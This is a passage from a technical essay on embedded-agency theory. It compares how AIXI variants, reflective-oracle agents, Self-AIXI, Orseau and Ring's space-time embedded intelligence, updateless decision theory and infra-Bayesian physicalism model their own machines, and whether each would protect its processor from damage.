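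Hardened AIXI also seems unable to do *anthropic reasoning*, or drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. For example, an agent that knew its engineers had built a hundred copies of it might estimate its chance of being the first. Wyeth is unsure whether this inability would cause problems in practice or is only a philosophical concern.

The last limit is that the agent learns about its machine only through interference that affects what it perceives. A person can read about brains and conclude that their own thoughts depend on one, but hardened AIXI may be unable to consider that it is part of the physical world until something goes visibly wrong with its actions, no matter how many computers it studies. Wyeth isn't certain of this, and he couldn't think of a case where it would do practical harm.

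In the comments on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares anticipated the reply that AIXI would learn to block cosmic rays because flipped bits lower its rewards. He dismissed this because it would take a "miraculous coincidence" for every flip to have that effect. In the radioactive room, no coincidence is needed, because the radiation replaces the action that the agent rates highest. By the agent's own estimate, then, a flip can't raise its expected reward.

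But a cosmic ray might instead alter code that runs only in an emergency. Until then, the agent's actions would match its recomputed choices, so it would have no evidence of the damage. It would also have no reason to prevent such damage unless it had already seen similar faults take effect after a delay.

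## Agents that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI reconstructs its past choices but assigns no probability to its next one. Another way to repair AIXI is to let its hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Each hypothesis then covers the whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper by researchers at Google and several universities, sets out a theory of such agents and calls this kind of hypothesis a *universe*.

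A program for a universe has no action tape to read. If it models a robot in a physical world, it might run as follows:

```
set the world to its starting state
in each cycle t:
    run the laws of physics until the machine sends an action
    read the output place and print a_t              (output bridge)
    run the laws of physics up to the next percept
    read the input place and print e_t               (input bridge)
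```

The output bridge in this program only reads the agent's action from the signal that the simulated circuits put on the motor cable, and nothing overrides the circuits. The program is Christiano's physics-only model, except that it has to predict the actions correctly as well as the percepts. The agent learns the effects of its actions from correlations. In the universes that fit its history, the signal for "left" usually comes just before an image of the arm going left, so the agent expects that image when it considers going left.

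### A choice as evidence about the world

AIXI's weights don't change when it acts. An agent that predicts its actions updates its weights after each action and again after each percept. With h for the history so far, λ for a universe and ρ for the weighted mixture of all universes, the update after action a is

```
weight of λ after a = weight of λ before a × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h)
```

After the agent acts, it gives more weight to universes in which that action had a high probability. It can also run this update before acting, once for each action it is considering, and compare the rewards it would then expect.

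In this invented example, a robot considers two universes equally likely. In one, its processor is intact and sends "left" nine times in ten. In the other, radiation has damaged the processor, which now sends "left" and "right" at random.

| Universe | Weight now | Chance of "left" | Weight after "left" | Weight after "right" | Reward from later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor intact | 1/2 | 0.9 | 9/14 | 1/6 | 10 |
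| Processor damaged | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5/14 | 5/6 | 4 |

Going right also brings an immediate reward of 1 in both universes. An agent that treats its action as a free input keeps the weights at 1/2, expects a total of 7 from left and 8 from right, and goes right. An agent that treats its action as evidence expects about 7.9 from left and 6 from right, because going right would suggest that its processor is damaged. It goes left and gives up the guaranteed reward of 1, although its choice can't repair the processor.

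The update is a sound way to learn from the past. Ten lefts in a row are evidence that the processor is intact, since a damaged one would probably have sent some rights. But using the same update to choose an action is doubtful.

Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*, in which the agent picks the action that would be the best news about its situation. AIXI's formula instead follows *causal decision theory*, which treats the action as an intervention from outside that carries no information about what led to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential approach because it lets an agent cooperate with its copies and today's language models also estimate ordinary conditional probabilities.

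### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build such an agent is to apply Solomonoff's original mixture M to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. It predicts the next percept by ordinary conditioning:

```
probability of e_t after history h and action a_t = M(h a_t e_t) ÷ M(h a_t)
```

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, taking the best available action at every later step. It doesn't use M's predictions of its own actions when it plans, although those predictions affect the weights of its hypotheses.

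Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. Its choices, like AIXI's, may be harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. None of its hypotheses would then describe its actions, which make up half of the sequence it is trying to predict. Since little can be proved about those actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them, and ask whether the agent would at least learn to predict its percepts.

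#### The environment that echoes each action

In the test environment, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. The environment is in its hypothesis class, so the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive number.

For joint AIXI's mixture, Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions drives this probability to 0. The proof applies the result about Solomonoff's predictor and an adversary who chooses every other bit. Along such a sequence, the predictor's probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If it were 0.9 at just 100 steps, the probability of the whole run would already be below 1 in 37,000.

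No computable sequence of actions has this effect. If a program generates the actions, the whole history is computable, and Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that M learns to predict it. An agent that has noticed the echo and sends 1 forever therefore avoids the effect, because a very short program prints that history.

The failure depends on M being a semimeasure. If joint AIXI normalises M, it does learn the echo. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are, in any deterministic environment that is in AIXI's hypothesis class and never stops sending percepts.

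This positive result is weaker than AIXI's guarantee. It sets no limit on how long learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness, though they leave the question open. Like AIXI's guarantee, it covers only the actions that actually occur.

They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the harmful sequences. The negative theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, while a deployed agent would choose its own. The theorem therefore shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, not that it would behave badly.

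In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that avoids the failure. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment that takes actions as given, then mixes these environments and updates their weights using only percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so no sequence of actions can drive its probability on the echo to 0. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, but updates those weights by causal standards.

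### Putting the agent in its own hypothesis class

*Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environments. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which remove this difference by giving the agent and its hypotheses the same extra power.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with a probability greater than q?" T may consult the same oracle while it runs, which seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whichever answer the oracle gives, T's output makes it wrong.

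The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly q. Here it answers yes half the time, so T outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly the threshold, so a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. If the expected rewards V(L) and V(R) lie between 0 and 1, it can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

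```
1/2 + 1/2 · [V(L) − V(R)]
```

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It goes left if the answer is yes and right if the answer is no. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then acts at random too.

The agent is now itself a program that consults the oracle, so a hypothesis class that contains all such programs includes worlds with the agent inside them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this to define *reflective AIXI*, which plans like AIXI but considers environments that can consult the oracle, including ones that contain other reflective AIXIs.

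This also removes a limit on how well the agent can predict the effects of damage to itself. No hypothesis available to exact AIXI can always predict the effect of Bensinger's memory pill, but reflective AIXI's hypotheses can query the oracle for what the agent would do with the shorter history. Reflective AIXI still takes its actions as a free input, so whether it gives such a hypothesis much weight depends on the rival output bridges, as with AIXI.

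The oracle also assigns the missing probability to one output or another when a program runs forever without producing an output. The completed hypotheses therefore have no missing probability to interpret as death. An agent of this kind can still represent death as a permanent percept with a reward of 0.

#### What limit computability adds

No computer can run an exact reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it ever more closely. Agents that use this oracle are limit computable too. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI, so reflective oracles make the agent easier to approximate and also place it in its own hypothesis class.

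They still regard reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power as a serious weakness. Because the agent can already consult the oracle any number of times, it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) revises and extends the 2016 paper on games between several learners. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game, and the new version adds a full proof for players who do. Each player predicts the others using a class of possible strategies and then plays the best reply to its predictions. To learn reliably, a player needs a *grain of truth*, meaning its beliefs give positive probability to what the others really do. But the others also play best replies, which may lie outside the class. Adding the missing strategies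 changes everyone's predictions and therefore the best replies, which may again lie outside the class.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that avoids this regress. It contains every computable strategy and best replies for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. If they don't know the rules, the result still holds for players that explore by *Thompson sampling*, picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting as if it were true.

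A single agent that predicts its own actions faces a similar regress, because its predictions affect the choices it is trying to predict. Wyeth and colleagues show that the same construction solves this case, which fills a gap in an earlier design called Self-AIXI.

### Separate beliefs about policy and environment

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 as an agent that relies on learning where AIXI relies on planning. It has one mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture ζ over policies, which predicts the agent's own actions. Percepts update only the first mixture, and actions update only the second. At each step, the agent chooses

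```
a_t = the action a with the highest expected reward if the agent takes a now
      and afterwards acts as ζ predicts
```

Self-AIXI optimises only the current action, then adds it to the history from which ζ learns. Over time, ζ comes to predict that the agent will keep optimising its actions this way, so the predicted future gets better without searching through long plans. Game-playing programs such as MuZero work similarly, by training a network to predict the moves that a search would recommend.

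An approximation to Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation to AIXI in three of five small test environments and matched it in the other two. Catt and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's.

One condition is that the class of policies behind ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues suggest adding it to the class with some positive weight, but that changes ζ, which can change Self-AIXI's policy. They leave the choice of class to future work, and the reflective-oracle construction provides a class that meets the condition.

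The other condition, which Catt and colleagues call *sensible off-policy*, concerns actions the agent doesn't usually take. Roughly, a single unusual action must not lead to situations where the agent falls much further short of the best possible reward than it does on its normal path. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition is hard to interpret and that requiring it nearly amounts to assuming what Catt and colleagues want to prove.

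### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose staying is worth 0.9, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). Let p be the probability the agent assigns to swimming once it has jumped.

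| Agent | Value of jumping | What it does if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action at every later step, like AIXI | 1 | jumps and swims |
| Acts later as it predicts, like Self-AIXI | p | stays |

The second agent jumps only if p is above 0.9. If it did jump, it would swim, because it would then compare swimming with sinking and pick the better one. But it never jumps, so it never finds this out and can go on doubting itself forever. AIXI can likewise stay with a poor button because it never presses the better one, but its false belief is about the environment, while this agent's is about itself.

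A designer could remove the agent's self-doubt by making it plan ahead, but Wyeth points out that such an agent would no longer reason about interference with its later actions. The agent's belief that it might sink is the same type of belief as its correct belief that it will misbehave in a radioactive room.

### One joint belief

In 2025, Wyeth combined the two approaches in *self-reflective AIXI*. This agent has a joint belief about actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, and optimises only the current action, as Self-AIXI does. Both the agent and its hypotheses have access to a reflective oracle, so its hypothesis class includes its own behaviour. The usual convergence results therefore apply to its predictions of both actions and percepts along the actual history.

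#### The two beliefs agree up to a constant factor

Wyeth shows that a joint belief is close to Self-AIXI's two separate beliefs when both approaches allow every hypothesis that can consult the oracle. P_joint is the probability that the joint belief gives to a history, and P_sep is the product of the probabilities from the two separate beliefs.

The pair of separate beliefs is itself one way of generating a whole history, so it is one of the hypotheses in the joint mixture. P_joint is therefore at least P_sep multiplied by that hypothesis's prior weight. In the other direction, the joint belief implies a prediction for each percept and a prediction for each action. The percept predictions form an environment, and the action predictions form a policy. Each has some prior weight in the corresponding separate mixture. This gives

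```
c · P_sep ≤ P_joint ≤ C · P_sep     for every history
```

where c and C are fixed positive numbers. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. The choice between them sets a starting bias that evidence can overcome.

The argument relies on the oracle. Without it, the percept predictions derived from a joint mixture may not belong to AIXI's hypothesis class, and the echo theorem shows that AIXI's mixture can give a run of percepts far more probability than joint AIXI's mixture does.

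#### Radiation without recomputing the past

Self-reflective AIXI learns about tampering from the actions its machine carries out. In the radioactive room example, a self-reflective robot's history would record 60 lefts and 40 rights. It would learn that it goes right 40% of the time in this room, so it would expect 0.6 per step there and choose the corridor, which gives 0.8. Hardened AIXI makes the same choice but has to recompute its whole past.

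The two agents differ if the radiation flips 90% of the actions. Hardened AIXI exploits the flips and earns 0.9 per step in the room. Self-reflective AIXI would still select "left" there and earn only 0.1. It predicts this, so it takes the corridor job at 0.8.

Wyeth describes two types of interference that the agent handles well. In one, the machine's action doesn't depend on the agent's selection, so every selection is equally good. In the other, the machine has a small chance of switching to a different action, with each alternative equally likely, so the best selection is the action that would be best for the machine to take. A machine that is sometimes broken and sometimes slightly noisy combines the two types, while one with swapped wires fits neither.

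#### Actions the agent is almost sure it won't take

An agent that predicts its own actions well can have trouble evaluating the actions it doesn't expect to take. If it is nearly certain that it will go left, it has to evaluate going right by imagining something it considers almost impossible, and the universes in which that happens may be unusual in other ways. In the earlier example with two universes, going right was evidence of radiation damage. If an intact processor sent "right" only once in a million steps, that evidence would be overwhelming.

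The calculation never divides by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history some positive probability, but the estimate may still not be sensible. Wyeth considers it an open question what happens as learning pushes the probabilities of some actions very close to 0, for example when an agent reads its own source code. His convergence argument for noisy machines avoids the problem by assuming a fixed minimum chance that the machine will carry out each action, so the agent sees what every action does.

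#### A convergence theorem that does not hold

Wyeth also tried to show that an agent of this kind approaches ideal planning if it trusts itself to keep following its own decision rule. His theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it will keep following this rule there. He claims that for a small enough δ, the agent's expected reward comes as close as desired to the best possible.

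He has since added a notice that the theorem is broken. The proof replaces the agent's estimate of its future reward with a chain of best choices, but the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He thinks a special type of oracle called a cooperative oracle might make a repair possible, but he doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated.

In Sink or swim, an agent can be right to trust itself and still miss the best outcome. Suppose it is 99.99% sure that it will follow its decision rule, and the rule tells it to stay on the island. Jumping would break the rule, so when the agent considers jumping, it relies on its beliefs about the remaining 0.01% of cases. Those beliefs may give only a 0.8 probability that it would swim. Jumping then looks worse than staying, so the rule does tell it to stay, and the agent's trust in itself is justified. It still earns 0.9 when it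 could have earned 1, and more confidence that it will follow its rule wouldn't help.

### How an agent treats its copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach mainly for worlds with several agents. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* hold beliefs about universes and update them on both actions and percepts. These beliefs must give every possible history a positive probability, which the paper calls a *grain of uncertainty*, and must have a grain of truth with respect to the real universe. The agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities.

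Unlike the real environment, the real universe includes the agent's policy. If a designer changes the agent's prior or its method of planning, the agent acts differently, so the universe it is trying to learn changes too. The grain of truth therefore has to hold for the universe that the agent's beliefs help to produce. The paper meets this requirement with reflective oracles. It also proves that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a universal predictor whose hypothesis class includes programs that use the predictor itself.

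#### Shared descriptions

The framework's central idea is *structural similarity*, which means that an agent's policy carries information about the rest of its universe. For a universe λ made up of policy π and environment ν, the paper measures it by

```
S = log [ weight of λ ÷ (weight of π × weight of ν) ]
```

If the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, S is 0 for every universe, and the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with separate beliefs. A preference for short programs always makes the two beliefs depend on each other to some extent. For example, if describing the agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe that contains an exact copy of it takes only a few more bits to specify the copy, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents requires a second full description.

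Suppose the policy and the environment, which contains the copy, each take 1,000 bits to describe separately but only 1,020 bits together. S is then 980 bits. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction loss is 1,020 bits with the joint belief and 2,000 bits with separate beliefs. The actual losses may differ by much less, and in some cases the two types of belief give identical predictions. The joint belief never predicts worse than separate beliefs on average over the universes the agent considers possible.

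#### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other 0. Whatever the copy does, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating, so an agent that treats its action as a free input defects. Its copy does the same, and both receive 1.

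When an embedded agent considers cooperating, its prediction of what the copy will do changes. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, each machine independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, each independently defects with probability 0.9. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the copy's chance of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, this chance becomes 0.18.

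| Agent's action | Chance that the copy cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.82 | 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 |
| Defect | 0.18 | 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36 |

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever it thought its copy was more than 75% likely to match its action. The two choices are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. No signal passes between the machines, and neither one causes the other's choice.

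The paper defines a new type of equilibrium, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent plays the best reply to its own beliefs and those beliefs agree with what happens. In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium. It is "subjective" because beliefs about actions that nobody takes can remain wrong.

#### What a broken copy teaches

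The same reasoning applies to damage. In the room of separate AIXIs that Bensinger's commenters imagined, the others learned little from seeing a neighbour crushed. But an embedded agent can describe itself and its copies with one shared routine. If an anvil crushes a copy and the copy's arm stops, the routine has to include that fact, which then applies to the agent's own machine too.

The agent's machine could be an exception to the rules that the other machines follow, but a universe with that exception would need extra code. If the exception took 10 bits, that universe would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of the one in which all the machines follow the same rules. Ordinary AIXI could also learn from a broken copy, but only if the copy had been carrying out AIXI's own actions. An embedded agent can learn from a separate machine that simply runs the same program.

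### Whether each agent would protect its machine

All the agents with joint beliefs can, in principle, learn to predict that damage changes their later actions. Whether they act on that prediction depends on how they plan. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two ways to plan. An agent using the *embedded best response* plans as if it will take the best action at every later step, so it ignores its predictions of its own behaviour, as joint AIXI does. A *one-step planner* optimises its current action and uses its self-predictions for the later ones.

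Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.9 per step and could save power by crushing its processor. It gives 99% weight to a universe in which the output cable then goes dead, the machine sends "no movement" forever and the reward is 0. It gives 1% weight to a universe in which the machine somehow keeps sending "left" and the reward is 1 per step.

A one-step planner expects a reward of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step after the crushing, so it spares the processor. Joint AIXI considers the plan of crushing the processor and then going left. In the first universe, the machine never sends "left" after the crushing, so conditioning on "left" eliminates that universe and raises the probability of the other to 100%. Joint AIXI therefore expects a reward of 1 per step and crushes its processor, even though it was 99% sure that this would disable it.

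The error would occur even if the probability of "left" were slightly above 0. If electrical noise on the dead cable looked like "left" once in a thousand steps, one imagined "left" would still raise the weight of the second universe from 1% to 91%, and two would raise it to 99.99%. In effect, the agent treats its planned action as strong evidence that it will be able to act. Ordinary AIXI would do better with the same beliefs. If it gave 99% to an instance rule under which its actions have no effect after the processor is crushed, choosing "left" would leave that weight at 99%, and AIXI would avoid crushing the processor.

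The paper also defines planners that look k steps ahead and use their self-predictions only beyond that point. Looking two steps ahead instead of one would solve sink or swim, because the agent would choose to swim as part of its plan and no longer wrongly doubt that it will. But the agent could then also plan "crush the processor, then go left" without the justified doubt that it will go left, with the same result as for joint AIXI.

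| Agent | Belief about its own actions | Later actions in its plans | If it expects damage to disable its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | none | the best ones | spares the machine, but has to learn an instance rule first |
| Joint AIXI | joint with percepts | the best ones | may destroy the machine anyway |
| Embedded best response | joint with percepts | the best ones | may destroy the machine anyway |
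| Self-AIXI | separate from percepts | the predicted ones | spares the machine |
| Self-reflective AIXI and one-step embedded planner | joint with percepts | the predicted ones | spares the machine |

The last column assumes that the agent already expects that damage will disable its machine and that it would receive less reward afterwards. A joint belief makes this much easier to learn. AIXI's instance rule needs an extra check for a working processor, which a joint hypothesis doesn't need because it has no action tape. When a simulated anvil crushes the simulated processor, the cable stops carrying signals and the program prints "no movement" without any special instruction. A universe in which the actions continue takes more code, because it has to generate them some other way, for example by simulating a hidden, intact processor.

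Self-AIXI doesn't get this advantage automatically. Its policy mixture can include a policy that stops moving after an anvil lands, since policies can depend on past percepts. But learning about circuits changes only Self-AIXI's beliefs about environments, so its beliefs about its own actions start without that knowledge.

Wyeth's constant factor limits how much the two types of belief can differ over a whole lifetime, but it is less reassuring about a single fatal event. Suppose the joint belief favours the physical account of the machine by 50 bits more than the separate beliefs do. Self-AIXI could gain those 50 bits of evidence by watching its actions go wrong after many kinds of mild damage. If it faces the anvil before then, it has to decide using odds for the physical account that are lower than the joint belief's by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15.

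## Theories without a fixed channel between agent and world

Every agent discussed so far sends its actions and receives its percepts through a channel that its designers fixed in advance. Even when an agent predicts its own actions, its hypotheses still take those actions from one place in the world and its percepts from another. Some theories drop the channel, so they need another way to connect the agent with physics. That connection determines what the agent loses when something destroys its machine.

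### An agent computed by its environment

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) treat the agent as a set of bits inside the environment's computation. They start from Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which AIXI maximises by definition, and change it step by step.

Legg's measure ignores how much computation an agent needs, so the agent it ranks highest would compute forever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore add *bounded optimality*, an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This approach compares only programs that fit on a given machine, which has a fixed amount of memory and runs a fixed number of steps per interaction. A program that runs out of time outputs a default action. Each program can also output its own replacement, so the agent can rewrite itself.

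In the next version, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The agent proposes a program for the next step, and the environment returns the program that will run. The two are usually the same, but an engineer could improve the code in between, or an anvil could erase it. Percepts and actions no longer need a channel, because the environment can write an image directly into the agent's memory and read an action from it. An outside machine still does the agent's computing, instantly and without using any resources.

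The last step removes that machine. The environment now runs the agent's program as part of its own computation, just as the physical world runs a real computer. The definition becomes

```
V(π_1 … π_t) = Σ_{π_t+1} ρ(π_t+1 | π_1 … π_t) · [γ_t+1 · u(π_1 … π_t+1) + V(π_1 … π_t+1)]

best agent = the initial program π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest V(π_1)
```

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ gives the probability of what that part will contain next. The utility u assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and the weights γ add up to 1 over all steps, so the total is finite.

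AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step, whereas Orseau and Ring's takes only one, over the initial program, and the environment determines what happens afterwards. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. The limit of l bits also applies only at the start, since the environment determines how large the agent later grows.

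#### The agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact for longest on average. It may have to learn to avoid gliders, but it doesn't need to state its goal anywhere in its code.

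The same measure can rank programs that treat their processor differently. Suppose engineers have two programs for a robot that can sort one parcel per step for 100 steps. The first relies on a port rule and removes the processor after 10 steps to save power, while the second leaves the processor in place. If ρ describes the robot correctly, the robot sorts nothing without a processor, so the first program sorts 10 parcels and the second sorts 100. With equal weights on all 100 steps, the measure ranks the second program higher, regardless of what either program predicts.

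The bridging law has moved out of the agent's hypotheses and into ρ, which the engineers use to compare programs. Traces of both bridges remain. ρ must specify where in the world the initial program starts, which amounts to an output bridge that operates only once. The utility function must also examine some part of the world. Orseau and Ring describe the later π_t as a window onto that part, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it began.

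Whether the best agent protects itself depends on the utility function. Orseau and Ring mention an alternative utility function that counts the live cells in the entire grid. The best program would then preserve itself only as long as its survival produced more live cells than its destruction would.

#### Too few assumptions

Wyeth objects that this framework assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The framework selects whichever program does best without describing how such a program works. If gliders are rare, the best use of the l bits might be a thick wall around the heart, with no learning. By contrast, AIXI's definition specifies how the agent predicts and plans, and the theorems about its learning depend on those details.

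Orseau and Ring show that for any agent, some environment recognises its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. No agent can therefore match all the others in every environment, even in the long run. They also admit that hiding the interaction between agent and environment makes the agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know far too little about ρ, the universe we live in. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said that Orseau and Ring's solution had problems and never really took off.

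Despite Wyeth's objection, the measure can still be used to judge finished programs. If ρ is accurate, the measure correctly gives a lower score to a robot that wrecks its own processor. But an accurate ρ already specifies whether the processor matters, so the engineers have to work out what AIXI was supposed to learn.

### Acting through every copy of a program

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, keeps an agent that reasons about its options. AIXI works out what would follow if an action arrived on the action tape. An updateless agent works out what would follow if its own program returned that action. It models the world as a program that may run the agent's program, here called S, somewhere inside it:

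```
in each cycle:
    run the laws of physics up to the next cycle
    if the processor is intact:
        move the arm as S(camera image) directs
    otherwise:
        leave the arm hanging
    pay out the reward
```

The agent derives the reward that would follow from each possible output of S and returns the output with the highest reward. The output of S affects the world only where the world runs S, so it has no effect once an anvil has crushed the only processor. The agent therefore expects what an instance rule would predict, without an output bridge that overrides physics by setting the voltage on a wire from outside.

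A realistic model of the world contains circuits or particles, none of them labelled as S. The agent has to discover that some of these circuits compute S, and one way is by proof. If it can prove that another program returns the same output as S for every input, then assuming that S returns "left" implies that the other program does too. This holds even if the other program is written in a different programming language or runs on a different chip in another country.

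Identifying an agent's copies by proof is more flexible than relying on an instance rule's physical description of the machine, but no general method can settle every case. If the agent finds no proof that a real copy of itself is one, it may treat that copy as an unrelated part of the world.

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a crate, and their computers receive the same image. If both lift, each gets a reward of 10. A robot that lifts alone damages its arm and gets −5, and a robot that doesn't lift gets 0. An agent that acts only through its own port, and gives the other robot a 1/4 chance of lifting, expects 1/4 × 10 − 3/4 × 5 = −1.25 from lifting, so it doesn't lift. An updateless agent that has proved the robots' programs equivalent compares 10 for lifting with 0 for not lifting, so it lifts.

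Unlike AIXI, the updateless agent doesn't have to watch the copy first, but it must know its own program and the copy's. AIXI's definition doesn't include this knowledge.

#### Copies that see different things

Copies in different rooms receive different percepts and may have to act differently. An updateless agent handles this by choosing a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts. It evaluates the rule by what all the instances of S would do under it, and is called "updateless" because it does so without first updating on what it currently sees. It never has to work out which instance it is.

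A machine's value is then how much worse the best available rule would do without it. Suppose the remaining work is worth 100 and either of two machines could do all of it. Losing one machine doesn't reduce the value the agent can achieve, but losing both reduces it by 100. An updateless agent would therefore have a strong reason to protect its last machine, but might readily sacrifice one that has a working backup.

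#### What Yudkowsky thinks is missing

In a LessWrong exchange about naturalized induction, Yudkowsky granted that updateless decision theory may solve one part of the bridging problem. When an agent chooses a rule for its own percepts, that choice should in principle imply the matching rule for an equivalent process whose percepts take another form, so the bridging law would have less to specify.

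But to draw such conclusions, the agent needs what he called a "math intuition module", and nobody has one. This is difficult because the agent has to reason about outputs its program doesn't return. If S returns "left", then "S returns right" is a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. An agent that had proved it would go left could also prove that going right would pay a million, or that it would pay nothing.

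Yudkowsky listed several other gaps:

- which universes the agent should consider, and with what prior probabilities;
- how exactly it should identify the processes in a universe that are computationally equivalent to itself;
- how it can reason about large objects when its model is too small to simulate their atoms;
- how it should modify itself, given that it consists of parts;
- how it should update when nothing determines in advance what counts as its senses.

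His own version of the theory still relies on an input channel, because it selects a map from sequences of sensory data to actions. Another commenter's version selects a program for an abstract robot, which also has input channels.

The most important gap for self-preservation is how to identify equivalent processes. Updateless decision theory replaces the search for a port with a search for computations, so it needs a precise criterion for when a physical system computes something. If the criterion is too loose, almost any complicated object might count as running S under some elaborate translation, perhaps including the debris of a crushed processor. The agent would then have no reason to keep the processor whole.

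### Which programs a universe runs

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. They call a complete table of program outputs a *computational universe*. One table might list 63 as the output of the program that multiplies 7 by 9, while another lists 16. Only one table is correct, but an agent with limited computing power can't check every entry.

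The two parts of the belief depend on each other. Someone who types 7 × 9 into a calculator may not know the answer or what the screen will show, but knows that the two will match. Kosoy and Appel use links like this to determine which programs the world runs.

The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent doesn't always have a single probability for an event, a condition economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It can hold a credal set (a set of probability distributions), as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does when it treats missing probability as ignorance, and it then judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. The agent especially needs this uncertainty about program outputs because, as Kosoy explains, an agent that is certain of the answer to 2 + 2 would always conclude that the universe is running 2 + 2.

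#### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that turns a joint belief about physics and program outputs into a belief about which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned something else.

Suppose a program P returns 0 or 1, and a lamp may or may not depend on its output. The agent knows how the lamp would behave in each case but assigns no probability to P's output.

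| Lamp | Chance that it is lit if P returns 1 | Chance that it is lit if P returns 0 | Probability that the universe runs P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired to P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loosely wired to P | 0.9 | 0.3 | at least 0.6 |
| Not wired to P | 0.5 | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 |

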